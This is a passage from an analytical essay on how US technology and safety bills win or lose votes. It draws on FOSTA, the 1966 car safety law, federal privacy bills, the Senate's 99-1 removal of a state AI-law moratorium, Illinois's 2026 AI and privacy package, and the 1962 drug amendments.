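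Abigail Slater, the association's general counsel, explained the objections to the Senate Commerce Committee that September. The bill covered "knowing conduct" that assists or facilitates trafficking. Slater argued that a prosecutor could satisfy that wording by showing that a platform knew its users communicated with one another, even if it knew nothing about the trafficking (*Testimony of Abigail Slater*, 2017). She warned that companies would stop looking for trafficking if what they found could make them liable, and that they would face different rules in every state. The committee also heard from Yvonne Ambrose, whose 16-year-old daughter, Desiree Robinson, was murdered on Christmas Eve 2016 by a man who found her through a Backpage ad.

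On November 3, 2017, the Internet Association switched from opposing the sex-trafficking bill to supporting it. Sponsors had agreed to specify that a website would be liable only if it knowingly assisted trafficking, and that state officials must base their cases on federal law. Kang's *In Reversal, Tech Giants Back Sex Trafficking Bill* reported that lawmakers called these changes modest. Axios' *Why Google and Facebook folded on sex-trafficking bill* reported that the negotiation ended nine minutes before the deadline for sending the new text to the committee.

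The industry was under several kinds of pressure by then. Executives from Facebook, Google and Twitter had spent that week answering hostile questions about Russian propaganda in the 2016 election. Disney, 21st Century Fox, Oracle and HP, which Kang described as rivals of the internet companies, supported the bill. The industry also wanted to save its effort for a fight over political advertising. One industry source told Axios, "This is grudging, but a recognition of the politics."

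Facebook had resisted less than Google. The New York Times later reported that Facebook had broken with other tech companies to repair its relations with both parties in Congress. Techdirt's *Facebook's Policy Team Steamrolled On FOSTA By Sheryl Sandberg's Personal Priorities* (2018) compares that account with one from Bloomberg, which attributed the decision to Sandberg, the company's chief operating officer. Both accounts could be true, and neither suggests that Facebook had come to like the bill.

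The Commerce Committee approved the amended bill unanimously. Portman had introduced it with about two dozen senators, and by the final vote it had 68 cosponsors. In the House, Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, had a separate bill that created a new federal crime. On February 27, 2018, the House voted 308 to 107 to add the Senate bill's terms to Wagner's (House Democratic Cloakroom, *Tuesday, February 27, 2018 Daily Floor Review*, 2018). It then passed the combined bill, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), by 388 to 25 (Voteview, *115th Congress > House > Vote 798*, 2018).

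The Senate passed FOSTA by 97 to 2 on March 21, 2018 (U.S. Senate, 2018). That near-unanimous vote was 98% in favor, compared with 94% in the House. The two senators who voted no were Rand Paul and Ron Wyden. Wyden, who had helped write Section 230, had offered an amendment to fund investigations, but it failed when a procedural motion to save it lost by 21 to 78 (Senate Daily Press Gallery, 2018). Sponsors said that any amendment would send the bill back to the House and could kill it.

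In both chambers, many more members voted against the sponsors on the bill's terms than voted against final passage. Some of the 107 House members who did so may have preferred Wagner's original bill, but at least 82 of them did not vote against the combined bill.

### The critics, and what the law has done since

Companies and groups outside the Internet Association had not changed their minds. On the day of the reversal, the EFF wrote that the compromise had all the "fundamental flaws" of the original. The ACLU (2017) thought the amendments were significant improvements but still opposed the bill because it saw a risk to online speech and expected little benefit for victims. When FOSTA passed, the i2Coalition said in its *Statement On Passage Of Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act* that small and medium-sized internet businesses relied on the protection Congress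 had just reduced.

Federal authorities seized Backpage, FOSTA's main target, on April 6, 2018, five days before President Trump signed the bill. They used older laws, so Backpage's closure is not evidence that FOSTA worked. Craigslist had already closed its personals section on March 23, probably because it expected FOSTA to become law.

Three years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that prosecutors had used the new federal crime once, in June 2020. As of March 2021, no victim had received restitution or damages under that section, and a court had dismissed the only civil suit. Justice Department officials told GAO that the law was new and that older statutes worked well. From 2014 to 2020, the department had brought at least 11 cases against people who controlled such platforms, but investigating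 became harder because many platforms moved overseas after the seizure and FOSTA's enactment.

Zeng and colleagues studied the effects of the two closures by comparing cities where people had used Backpage and Craigslist heavily with cities where they had used them less. They found no effect on trafficking reports, prostitution arrests, murders of women or rapes. Within a month, other sites had gained nearly as many ads and visitors as the two had lost. These findings are evidence against the larger hopes for the closures and some of the worst fears about them. The study does not measure the effect of the law itself, which also gave victims a right to sue.

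Sex workers reported worse effects. *The illegal market for sex in the United States* (Shah, 2026) cites a survey of 98 people in which 73% said their finances had become less stable after Backpage closed and 34% reported more violence from clients. The surveyors recruited through social media and activist networks, so their respondents may not be typical. Shah concludes that the law's effect on trafficking is hard to estimate because nobody knows how much trafficking happens online. In December 2024, Warren and other members of Congress were still asking federal agencies to study the question (Warren, 2024).

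Victims have also had trouble using the right to sue. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled for Reddit in a case over sexual images of children that users had posted. The court held that victims must plausibly allege that the website's own conduct, not just a user's, broke the trafficking law (Goldman 2022, *Defendants Get Important FOSTA Win in 9th Circuit*).

### Car safety in 1966

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act passed without recorded opposition, although it set mandatory federal safety standards for one of the most powerful industries in the country. A Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff, a Connecticut Democrat, had begun hearings on car safety in March 1965. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* later that year. In the first chapter, he accused General Motors of selling a car, the Corvair, that was prone to spins and rollovers.

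Nader was at first one witness among many. Then, as Pop History Dig recounts, the public learned that General Motors had hired private investigators to look into him. This gave Nader the kind of scandal that Wilson thought an entrepreneur needed. The company's president apologized to him before Ribicoff's subcommittee in March 1966, and the carmakers soon gave up their fight against mandatory standards.

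On June 24 the Senate passed the bill 76 to 0, less than five hours after taking it up, according to *This Day In History*. The House passed its version 371 to 0 on August 17, according to a legislative history from the University of Delaware. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022) gives the House vote as 365 to 0, which is probably the count on the final text the two chambers negotiated.

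The carmakers still faced a strict law after their retreat. Both chambers strengthened the bill as it moved through Congress, and the University of Delaware history describes the result as much more stringent than the Johnson administration's first draft. But the act left the standards to a new agency, and when President Johnson signed it, he said the agency would work with the industry to set "reasonable yet realistic" ones. The carmakers fought many of those standards. The Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* quotes a General Motors letter urging the government to drop a requirement for passive restraints, such as airbags, and Lee Iacocca telling President Nixon privately that shoulder harnesses and headrests were "complete wastes of money".

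### Money and the status quo

Both laws are famous, so they may give a misleading picture of how often companies lose. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) avoided this problem by using a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, identified the sides in each dispute and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002.

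Policy did not change on about 60% of the issues. When it did change, the change was more often large than small. Lobbying budgets and campaign contributions were only weakly related to the results. One reason was that rich and poor groups often worked on the same side. Another was that existing policy already reflected earlier fights, in which wealthy interests had often done well, so those interests could get what they wanted by preventing change.

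The study is a limited guide to technology bills. It ended before today's largest platforms existed or had much presence in Washington. And because it began with issues that lobbyists were already working on, it could not measure how often money keeps an issue from coming up. Still, its main finding fits what happens to most bills in Congress. An industry that opposes a safety bill is usually defending the status quo, and it needs only one committee chair or party leader to agree. Its opposition is therefore more likely to prevent a vote than to produce a close one.

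### Does industry support bring the votes?

In 1966 the companies gave up largely because the bill had enough support that they were losing. FOSTA is harder to judge, but some people told Axios that the original version had a very real chance of passing, which suggests that the platforms joined an existing majority.

But the deal also seems to have won votes. John Thune, who chaired the Commerce Committee, wanted a compromise before he held a vote. A group of Democrats led by Kamala Harris withheld their support until the sponsors changed the text, then backed the bill on the same day as the Internet Association. Portman later said that the unanimous committee vote had "exceeded expectations", because many people had thought opponents might stop the bill there. Blumenthal gave much of the credit to Yvonne Ambrose's testimony. Sponsors often give credit generously on the day a bill passes,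 so we can't tell from this how much the endorsement mattered. I don't think the evidence shows that the companies had a veto. FOSTA would probably have passed without their support, but later and with more votes against it.

A company's endorsement is useful to a forecaster even when the company endorses a bill only because the bill is popular. Lobbyists follow vote counts closely, so a company that drops its opposition probably knows something about the likely result. But if a scandal made the bill popular and companies dropped their opposition as a result, treating the scandal and the companies' change of position as independent reasons to expect a wide margin counts the same evidence twice.

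### Did the companies weaken the bill?

A reader can judge where industry stands by comparing what companies asked for with what they got. On FOSTA, they won two of their main points and lost two.

| What the companies wanted | What the sponsors did |
|---|---|
| Liability only for websites that knowingly assist trafficking | Agreed |
| State cases based on federal law | Agreed |
| Justice Department approval before state attorneys general act | Refused |
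| No new liability in state cases | Refused |

People who wanted a strong law disagree about how much the concessions weakened FOSTA. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Lessons Learned from FOSTA-SESTA*, written seven years after passage, argues that the concessions "gutted the bill" and left it almost useless to survivors. In a Supreme Court brief, however, a group of child protection organizations wrote that FOSTA had "accomplished nothing" because lower courts had not followed its text (Child Protection Amici, 2026).

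The GAO's findings don't help us choose between them, because the crime that prosecutors used only once came from Wagner's House bill, not the text the Internet Association negotiated. The Reddit ruling is more relevant, since it concerned the right to sue. The companies had asked that websites be liable only if they knowingly assist trafficking, which makes it harder for victims to win. But the court also had to decide whose conduct counted, so the concessions can't explain the whole result.

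A forecaster should judge whether a bill is intact by comparing the introduced and final versions directly, not by whether its first supporters still back it. Continued support would have been misleading for FOSTA, because law enforcement and anti-trafficking groups supported the final text, as did the lawyer for Desiree Robinson's estate, and the complaints about concessions grew louder after the court losses. A forecaster should make the same comparison when interpreting AI developers' support for Illinois's SB 315, a frontier AI bill.

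### Telling support from silence

Companies rarely testify that they oppose protecting people, so their testimony needs careful reading. Slater told senators that her members shared the sponsors' goals and supported "targeted amendments" to Section 230, yet her association was trying to stop the bill as written. A witness who praises a bill's aim but asks for different text opposes the bill for now. By contrast, in its *Statement In Support Of The Bipartisan Compromise*, the Internet Association named the bill and endorsed it.

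Federal lobbying reports can show whether a company that made no public statement was paying attention to a bill, but not which side it was on. Lobbyists must file the reports every quarter, listing the issues and often the bills they worked on, along with the total they earned or spent. They do not have to give the client's position or divide the money among bills. If no filing mentions the bill, the company is more likely to have been indifferent to it.

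Trade associations let companies object to a bill without being named. A company that says nothing while its association fights a bill should be counted as an opponent, unless it has publicly disagreed with the association. It also matters which companies the association represents. The Internet Association's reversal was good evidence about the largest platforms. But Engine, which represents smaller internet companies, remained critical, and Politico's *Senate Passes Sex Trafficking Bill in Defeat for Weakened Tech Industry* describes Engine and the trade group NetChoice as scrambling to stop or dilute the bill while Sandberg praised it.

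Companies can also pay others to object to a bill. Some companies list the groups they fund, and foundations report their grants in tax filings, but many advocacy groups can keep their donors' names private, so finding no payment is weak evidence that there was none. A payment also doesn't show that the money determined the group's position. The ACLU, for example, had been suing over restrictions on internet speech since the 1990s, so even a large donation from a platform would be a poor explanation for its opposition to FOSTA.

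## How to judge the bill's terms

Legislators can agree that something is harmful and still split over a bill to stop it, because the bill also decides who makes the rules, who can sue a company and who pays. Members already hold positions on those questions from years of unrelated bills. A Republican who wants chatbots to stop encouraging suicide may have spent a decade opposing class-action lawsuits, and a Democrat who wants a national privacy law may have helped write the state law it would replace. The terms also attract groups with little interest in the harm itself, such as governors defending state powers and business associations fighting lawsuits.

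### The terms that cost votes, and the terms that keep them

A federal law can set a ceiling, which preempts stricter state rules, or a floor, which allows them. Suppose a state makes companies delete a customer's data within 15 days of a request, and Congress then sets a limit of 45 days. Customers in that state would keep the 15-day limit under a floor but might have to wait 45 days under a ceiling. Companies that operate nationally usually want a ceiling so that they can follow one set of rules. Officials in states with strict laws object because they would lose protections they have already won. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* notes that Democrats in Congress have generally wanted a floor. Republicans are more open to a ceiling, but many also defend their own states' laws.

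A private right of action divides the parties more predictably. Most Republicans and business groups want only the government to enforce a law, while most Democrats and consumer groups want harmed people to be able to sue too. *Concerns with SB 340, the Illinois Consumer Data Privacy Act* (2026), by the software trade group BSA, argues that private lawsuits would lead courts to interpret a law inconsistently and lawyers to pursue technical violations that hurt nobody, whereas an attorney general can choose the most serious cases and publish guidance. Supporters of private lawsuits usually reply that an agency with few staff, or with leaders who dislike the law, may bring no cases. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty is open to this criticism because only the FTC can enforce it.

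The size of the award matters as well. If a law gives every affected person $1,000 without proof of loss, a company that violates it for a million users faces claims of $1 billion. If the law covers only actual damages, users have to prove their losses, and few will try unless they were badly hurt. Companies therefore have much less reason to fight a bill that covers only actual damages.

A broad scope loses votes because it gives more companies a reason to call their legislators. A new agency or spending program lets a member oppose the cost without opposing the aim. It can also send the bill through another committee, such as the appropriations committees that stop so many bills in California. Still, the car safety law of 1966 passed even though it created a new agency. Limits on speech lose votes in both parties and give opponents a respectable argument that a court will strike the law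 down, as in the dispute over a duty of care for social media. Sponsors can sometimes avoid this problem, as those of the 1988 video privacy law did by leaving newspapers out of it.

Sponsors who want a wide margin usually choose a narrow duty, an existing enforcer and a delayed start. A narrow duty gives companies outside the definition no reason to get involved. Using an existing enforcer, such as the FTC or a state attorney general, means members don't have to vote to create a new one. A delay gives companies time to prepare and postpones their costs. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty had all three. These features can also weaken a law, particularly if the existing enforcer has too few staff for the added work.

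Dates and sums are easier to negotiate than principles because the two sides can meet halfway. There is no obvious midpoint between letting people sue and forbidding it, though negotiators of a federal privacy bill compromised in 2022 by delaying the right to sue.

### Federal privacy bills since 2022

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have set national rules for how companies collect and use personal data. As a compromise, Republicans would get an override of many state privacy laws, and Democrats would get a private right of action. That right would have begun four years after the rest of the law, but the sponsors shortened the delay to two years before the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted, according to WilmerHale (2022). The committee approved the bill 53 to 2 on July 20, 2022, and IAPP's *A view from DC* recounts that members broke into applause.

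Both no votes came from California Democrats. One of them, Anna Eshoo, had led an attempt to make the bill a minimum standard that states like hers could exceed. California had passed its own privacy law in 2018, and its officials lobbied hard against letting the federal bill override it. Brookings concluded that they won over the person they most needed to persuade, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a San Francisco Democrat. In September, Pelosi praised Democrats for winning consumers a right to seek damages, according to Privacy World. But she said that Governor Gavin Newsom and others had told her the bill did not "guarantee the same essential consumer protections" as California's law (Axios' *Pelosi rejects bipartisan privacy bill* (2022)). The bill never got a floor vote.

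California may not have been the only fatal obstacle. The bill had no Senate counterpart when the committee voted. Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had objected to earlier versions over forced arbitration, the contract terms that undercut a right to sue by sending customers' disputes to a private arbitrator. Advertisers opposed the bill too, and 4As, the ad agencies' trade association, named both preemption and the private right of action among its reasons. Even if Pelosi had allowed a vote, the bill could well have passed the House and failed in the Senate.

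The committee voted 96% in favor, but the vote mostly measured support among people who had taken part in the bargain. The officials with the most to lose from preemption had no vote on the committee, and they needed only the Speaker's agreement.

In 2024, Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee, proposed the American Privacy Rights Act. Their joint sponsorship addressed one weakness of the earlier bill, since the chairs of both committees now supported the same proposal. It also combined preemption with a right to sue, but it made less progress than the earlier bill. Feiner reported in *A meeting to consider a bipartisan privacy bill just crumbled* that the House committee abruptly canceled a June meeting to consider the bill. The proposal lapsed when that Congress ended.

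House Republicans wrote the next version, the SECURE Data Act, without Democrats. The committee announced it on April 22, 2026, and John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, sponsors it. The bill would let people see, correct and delete their data, and would override most state privacy laws. Hunton (2026) describes it as largely following the approach of most states with comprehensive privacy laws. PYMNTS reported before the announcement that the draft closely followed Kentucky's statute, which gives individuals no right to sue.

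Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said the bill protected "corporations and their bottom line". Members divided along party lines at a subcommittee hearing on June 3 (StateScoop (2026)), and no committee had voted on the bill by then. Kerry (2026), a Brookings scholar, compared the bill with the earlier bipartisan attempts and judged that it deepened the divide. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

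Congress has come no closer to a privacy law since 2022. A bill that combined preemption of state laws with a right to sue won 53 of 55 committee votes, while a version that keeps the preemption Republicans want but drops the right to sue has so far attracted only Republicans. This suggests that removing a contested term doesn't always widen support. If one side accepted another term in exchange for the contested one, removing it can lose that side's support entirely.

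### How a moratorium on state AI laws lost 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill with a provision to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) lists Microsoft, Meta and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios among the provision's supporters. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote a version that put states' federal internet grants at risk if they regulated AI.

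According to Axios (2025), some Republican senators objected to the moratorium because they thought their states already had valuable AI laws, and others because they did not want to endanger popular grants. Inside Privacy counts legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republicans could remove it from the budget bill.

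Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the Republicans who objected, because the moratorium threatened state laws on child safety and privacy. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz agreed to shorten it from ten years to five and to exempt some kinds of state law. She withdrew from the deal the next day, saying the text could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (*Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*). She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to delete the moratorium.

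Early on Tuesday, July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the AI moratorium from the budget bill. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against removing it (Broadband Breakfast, *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*). Cruz voted to delete his own provision. He blamed "outside interests" for the deal's collapse and said that many of his colleagues would rather not vote on the matter. Later that day the Senate passed the budget bill 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie (MeriTalk).

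The 99 to 1 vote is weak evidence of how many senators oppose preemption. Once the deal collapsed, the moratorium was going to lose, and a senator who voted to keep it would have angered state officials without saving it. The vote was also on only one kind of preemption, which would have suspended state rules without replacing them with comparable federal ones. Blackburn said that Congress should first pass preemptive federal laws on children's safety and privacy, and Cantwell welcomed the chance to write "a new federal framework" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*), so neither was defending a permanent right of states to regulate AI.

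The White House kept trying to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order discouraging states from "excessive" AI regulation. The administration threatened, among other things, to withhold broadband money, a threat similar to the one in Cruz's provision. An executive order can't override a state law as an act of Congress can, so states could keep regulating AI. Blackburn later talked with the White House about combining the Kids Online Safety Act with limits on state AI laws, which was consistent with what she had said in July. She had objected to limiting state laws without getting enough in return, and a children's safety law might be enough.

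### Five votes in one Illinois session

On May 21, 2026, the Illinois Senate voted on a package of AI and privacy bills. The same senators voted on the same day, and Democrats led every bill, so comparing these votes reveals more about the bills than comparing votes from different legislatures can. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026), a republished Chicago Tribune report, gives the Senate totals.

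| Bill | Main requirement | Committee vote, May 13 | Senate vote | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 316 | AI companions must detect signs of suicide risk and refer users to help | Unanimous | 57–0 | 100% |
| SB 318 | No bots to buy event tickets beyond posted limits | Unanimous | 57–0 | 100% |
| SB 317 | Businesses must disclose that a customer is dealing with an automated system | Unanimous | 56–1 | 98% |
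| SB 340 | Limits on using and selling personal data, with a ban on selling the most sensitive kinds | 9–4 | 54–3 | 95% |
| SB 343 | No setting of rents through shared software | 9–4 | 34–21 | 62% |

The Tribune described SB 317 as covering phone calls, while its sponsors described it as covering chat systems. Either way, businesses must make a short announcement, which costs them very little. The ticket bill targets an obviously unsympathetic group, people who use bots to buy up concert tickets, and few people will lobby to protect the practice.

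The privacy and rent bills are the most useful pair to compare. Both started with 9-to-4 party-line votes in the same committee on the same day, but eight days later one lost three votes on the floor and the other lost 21.

Laura Murphy, the privacy bill's sponsor, changed how people could enforce it. Her first version let individuals sue. On May 14, BSA praised the bill's structure but "strongly" recommended removing that right. Murphy filed a new version on May 19, and the committee approved it 12 to 1 the next day, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0340*. Sue Rezin, a Republican, also signed on as a chief co-sponsor on May 20. Small drafting choices can matter too, even on the morning of a vote. Illinois's consumer fraud law has its own section letting people sue, so on May 21 Murphy filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 340* (2026), which stated that the section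 did not apply.

Murphy's revision made other changes too, so removing the right to sue may not account for every vote she gained. But the revised bill still placed strict duties on companies, so Republicans seem to have objected more to private lawsuits than to those duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0340 Engrossed*, the text the Senate passed, bans the sale of sensitive data and lets companies collect it only when "strictly necessary" for a service the customer requested. It leaves enforcement to the attorney general and county prosecutors, who until 2029 must first give a company 30 days to fix a violation.

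The text also bars cities and counties from regulating consumer data privacy, a smaller-scale form of preemption, yet the vote was 54 to 3. Preemption probably loses a bill few votes when there are few local rules to override and no powerful official to defend them, unlike in California's fight with Congress.

Murphy's concession, removing the right to sue, won over legislators but not CCIA, another technology trade group. CCIA (2026) called the change "meaningful progress" but kept opposing the privacy bill. It wanted a looser limit on data use, clearer definitions and enforcement by the attorney general alone.

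The rent bill kept its most disputed term. The bill would amend the state's antitrust law to forbid "price coordination", which means collecting landlords' nonpublic data and using it to recommend rents. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0343 Engrossed* applies the ban to companies that sell such a service and to anyone who uses or subscribes to one. The clause on users does not require that they know what the software does.

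Illinois Realtors, the state's real estate association, objected that small landlords can't control or even see the algorithms in the software they rent. In its *May 22, 2026 State Capitol Report* (2026), the association argued that the provider should bear the liability, and attributed the amendment to RealPage, which makes rent-setting software. A software company would have an interest in sharing liability with its customers, though providers remain liable under the text. Realtors and landlords work in every senator's district, while the companies that objected to the privacy bill are mostly elsewhere.

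The association called the vote partisan, which is nearly right. But Republicans hold only 19 of the chamber's 59 seats, so at least two Democrats also voted no. Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Vote* (2026), the official record, shows that Michael Hastings was one of them. Some Republicans may have opposed any new regulation of rents, no matter who was liable. The sponsor never removed the clause on users, so the vote doesn't show how many Republicans would have accepted a narrower bill.

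A right to sue does not always divide legislators. No senator voted against SB 316, even though Illinois General Assembly's *SB0316 Engrossed* lets anyone who suffers actual damage from a violation sue the company and preserves product liability claims. The version of SB 317 that left committee also allowed suits for damages, according to Schweikert (2026), in *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*.

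Several features of SB 316 may have made its lawsuits easier to accept. It has no fixed award per violation. Its main duty is specific: to have a protocol for spotting expressions of suicidal thoughts, direct the user to a crisis service, and take reasonable measures against content that encourages or explains self-harm. It mostly excludes customer service bots, smart speakers, games and navigation systems. It also concerns children who have died. Erica Harriss, a Republican senator, said it sends a message that "protecting kids in today's digital age still matters" (Rewind 93.5). Because the bill combines all these features, we can't tell which of them the right to sue depended on.

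The bill still faced industry opposition when it reached the House. On May 27, NetChoice (2026), a trade group for large internet companies, told a House committee that private suits and product liability would expose developers to unlimited claims for behavior they couldn't foresee. It also argued that the bill would cover productivity software and other workplace tools. That objection looks overstated, because the text exempts bots designed and marketed mainly for such business uses. The liability objection is more serious, because a company could follow the required protocol and still lose a product liability case.

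The privacy bill passed the Senate by a wide margin but died in a House committee when the session ended on May 31. The House had not passed the rent bill by mid-June either, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 343*. SB 315, the package's frontier AI bill, passed both chambers.

### Reading a bill clause by clause

Before a bill reaches the floor, a forecaster can look for signs that it might lose votes by reading its text and the letters that interest groups send to committees.

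1. Find the text that members will actually vote on. Late amendments can change the terms, and both Murphy and the sponsor of the ticket bill filed theirs within two days of the vote (Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 318* (2026)).
2. For each clause that imposes a duty, write down who must do what, who can enforce it, what a violation costs and which existing laws the clause would displace. Definitions belong here, because they decide how many companies have a reason to object.
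3. Beside each clause, name the organized groups that would lose from it, and check what they have asked for. A letter that praises most of a bill and requests one deletion, like BSA's, shows where a sponsor could buy support.
4. Mark a clause "gatekeeper" if it offends someone who can keep the bill off the floor, "bloc" if it conflicts with a position that most of one party takes on other bills, and "scattered" if it would lose only a few members.
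5. Compare the likely losses with the 10% that near-unanimous passage allows. That is five no votes among 57 Illinois senators, or 43 if every member of the US House votes. A minority party nearly always has more members than that, so one "bloc" clause is usually enough to rule out a near-unanimous vote.
6. Mark the bill again after every amendment. Ask whether a deleted clause was part of a trade, as the right to sue was in the 2022 privacy bill, because its supporters may leave with it.

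Adding the marks together would count some opponents more than once, because the same members often object to several clauses. In 2022, for example, the advertisers who disliked preemption also disliked the right to sue.

Illinois's rent bill would have been easy to mark in advance. Illinois REALTORS's *May 15, 2026 State Capitol Report* (2026), published six days before the vote, objected to the clause on users and announced a plan to defeat the bill in the House. Republicans had already opposed it in committee. With a "bloc" mark, the forecast would have been about 19 no votes, close to the actual 21. That forecast depended heavily on the committee vote, however. The 2022 privacy bill did far better in committee, and only a "gatekeeper" mark beside its preemption clause would have indicated that the Speaker might never schedule it.

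## How to judge whether the timing and the route are right

A bill can address a concrete harm, on terms both parties accept, face no serious opposition from industry, and still wait for years. Americans had hated robocalls long before Congress passed the TRACED Act in 2019. Legislators have time for only a few subjects, so something has to make them take up a problem now. The sponsors then need a route to a vote before the session ends.

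### Three theories of timing

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the best-known theory of timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces his theory to the "garbage can" model of organizations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon described three streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as problems, perhaps because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists draft and revise, often for years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream includes elections, changes of leadership and the public mood.

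A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Somebody still has to connect the three before the window closes. If this theory is right, the first thing to check is whether a finished bill already exists, because sponsors can seldom write one and win agreement on it in the few weeks that public attention lasts.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why most policies barely change for decades and then change a great deal at once. They argued that Congress can attend to few issues at a time and leaves the rest to small groups of officials, committees and companies that see an issue the same way. Such a group keeps control until its opponents change how people see the issue or take it to someone outside the group. In the 1950s, for example, a federal commission,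 one congressional committee and the industry ran civilian nuclear power and presented it as cheap, clean energy. Critics drew attention to its dangers and took their case to courts, state regulators and other committees. The group had lost control before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

Baumgartner and Jones later found a similar pattern in federal budgets. Year-to-year changes were tiny or huge more often than a bell curve would predict, and moderate less often. On this theory, an observer should watch for committees taking up an issue that others used to handle, as the Senate Judiciary Committee did with chatbots.

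Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which draw public and official attention to a problem. Kingdon had used the term loosely, so Birkland set criteria for it. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm, or reveal that greater harm is possible, and the harm must fall on a particular place or community. The public and officials must learn of it at almost the same time, which gives officials and companies little chance to prepare a response.

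Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The response depended heavily on who was already organized. Seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to argue for research and stronger buildings, but hurricanes had no comparable group of experts, and Congress mostly discussed relief. Environmental groups could show pictures of the damage from the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill, whereas after Three Mile Island the two sides disputed whether the accident had hurt anyone. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) reported that most focusing events changed which issues dominated their field, and that interest groups then often tried to widen or contain the discussion.

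The Exxon Valdez spill also led to a near-unanimous law. Bills on liability for oil spills had been stuck since the 1970s, largely because the House and Senate disagreed about overriding stricter state laws. Seventeen months after the spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which left the state laws in place, and nobody in either chamber voted against the final text.

All three theories explain why Congress takes up an issue better than they explain how lopsided the vote will be. A policy window can open for a bill that passes by one vote. An event may widen the margin by making a no vote harder to defend while people are paying attention, but that is an inference from a few cases.

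The theories are also easy to fit to a known result, because after a law passes, a historian can nearly always find a crisis, an old draft and a helpful election. A forecaster should therefore write down in advance what would count as an open window.

### Thalidomide and the drug amendments of 1962

Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, had been investigating the drug industry for more than two years before most Americans heard of thalidomide. In December 1959 the Senate antitrust subcommittee he chaired began hearings on drugs that sold for many times what they cost to make. To lower prices, the bill he introduced in April 1961 would have made companies license their patented drugs to competitors after three years. It would also have required evidence that a new drug worked, while the 1938 law then in force required evidence only that it was safe.

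Drug companies and the American Medical Association opposed the bill, and the Judiciary Committee removed the patent provision. In June 1962, Kennedy administration officials and aides to senior committee members met privately with industry lawyers and agreed on a weaker text. They did not tell Kefauver, who denounced the deal on the Senate floor. By early July he had little chance of passing a strong bill.

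Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in many countries also gave to pregnant women for nausea. It injured about 10,000 babies, many of whom were born with missing or shortened limbs, and its German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961. The American company William S. Merrell had applied in 1960 to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of safety. She had to, because under the 1938 law an application took effect automatically if the agency did not act in time.

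On July 15, 1962, the Washington Post ran Kelsey's story on its front page after a tip from Kefauver's staff. The public soon learned that Merrell had already sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over a thousand American doctors, supposedly for research, and that many patients had not known the drug was experimental.

In early August, President Kennedy asked the committee to strengthen the bill, and it did. The Senate passed the bill 78 to 0 on August 23, and the House passed its version in September, also with no votes against. Kennedy signed the final text on October 10, 18 months after Kefauver introduced the bill but only 87 days after the Post's article.

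The new law required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug was effective and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. It also required researchers to get patients' consent, with some exceptions. It gave the FDA more control over factories and advertising but did not restore the patent provision.

Thalidomide was a better argument for some of these rules than for others. The rules on research and approval addressed weaknesses that the case had exposed. But thalidomide did work as a sedative, so a requirement to prove effectiveness would not have kept it off the market, and Kelsey had kept it off under the old law. Congress passed the effectiveness rule in response to a safety scandal because Kefauver had already drafted it. This is close to Kingdon's description of a solution that exists for some time before a suitable problem comes along.

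In May 1962, Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist, described the injured babies to a House subcommittee, but the facts alone were not enough, and little happened. In July, a front-page story covered the same harm and an American heroine, while a drug bill was already before the Senate.

The votes were unanimous partly because of timing, but also because the harm was concrete, its victims were babies, and the committee had dropped the patent provision, which threatened the companies' profits most directly. Without the scandal, Congress would probably have passed a weaker bill or none that year. But some senators would probably have voted no even after the scandal if the bill had kept the patent provision.

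### Equifax and Cambridge Analytica

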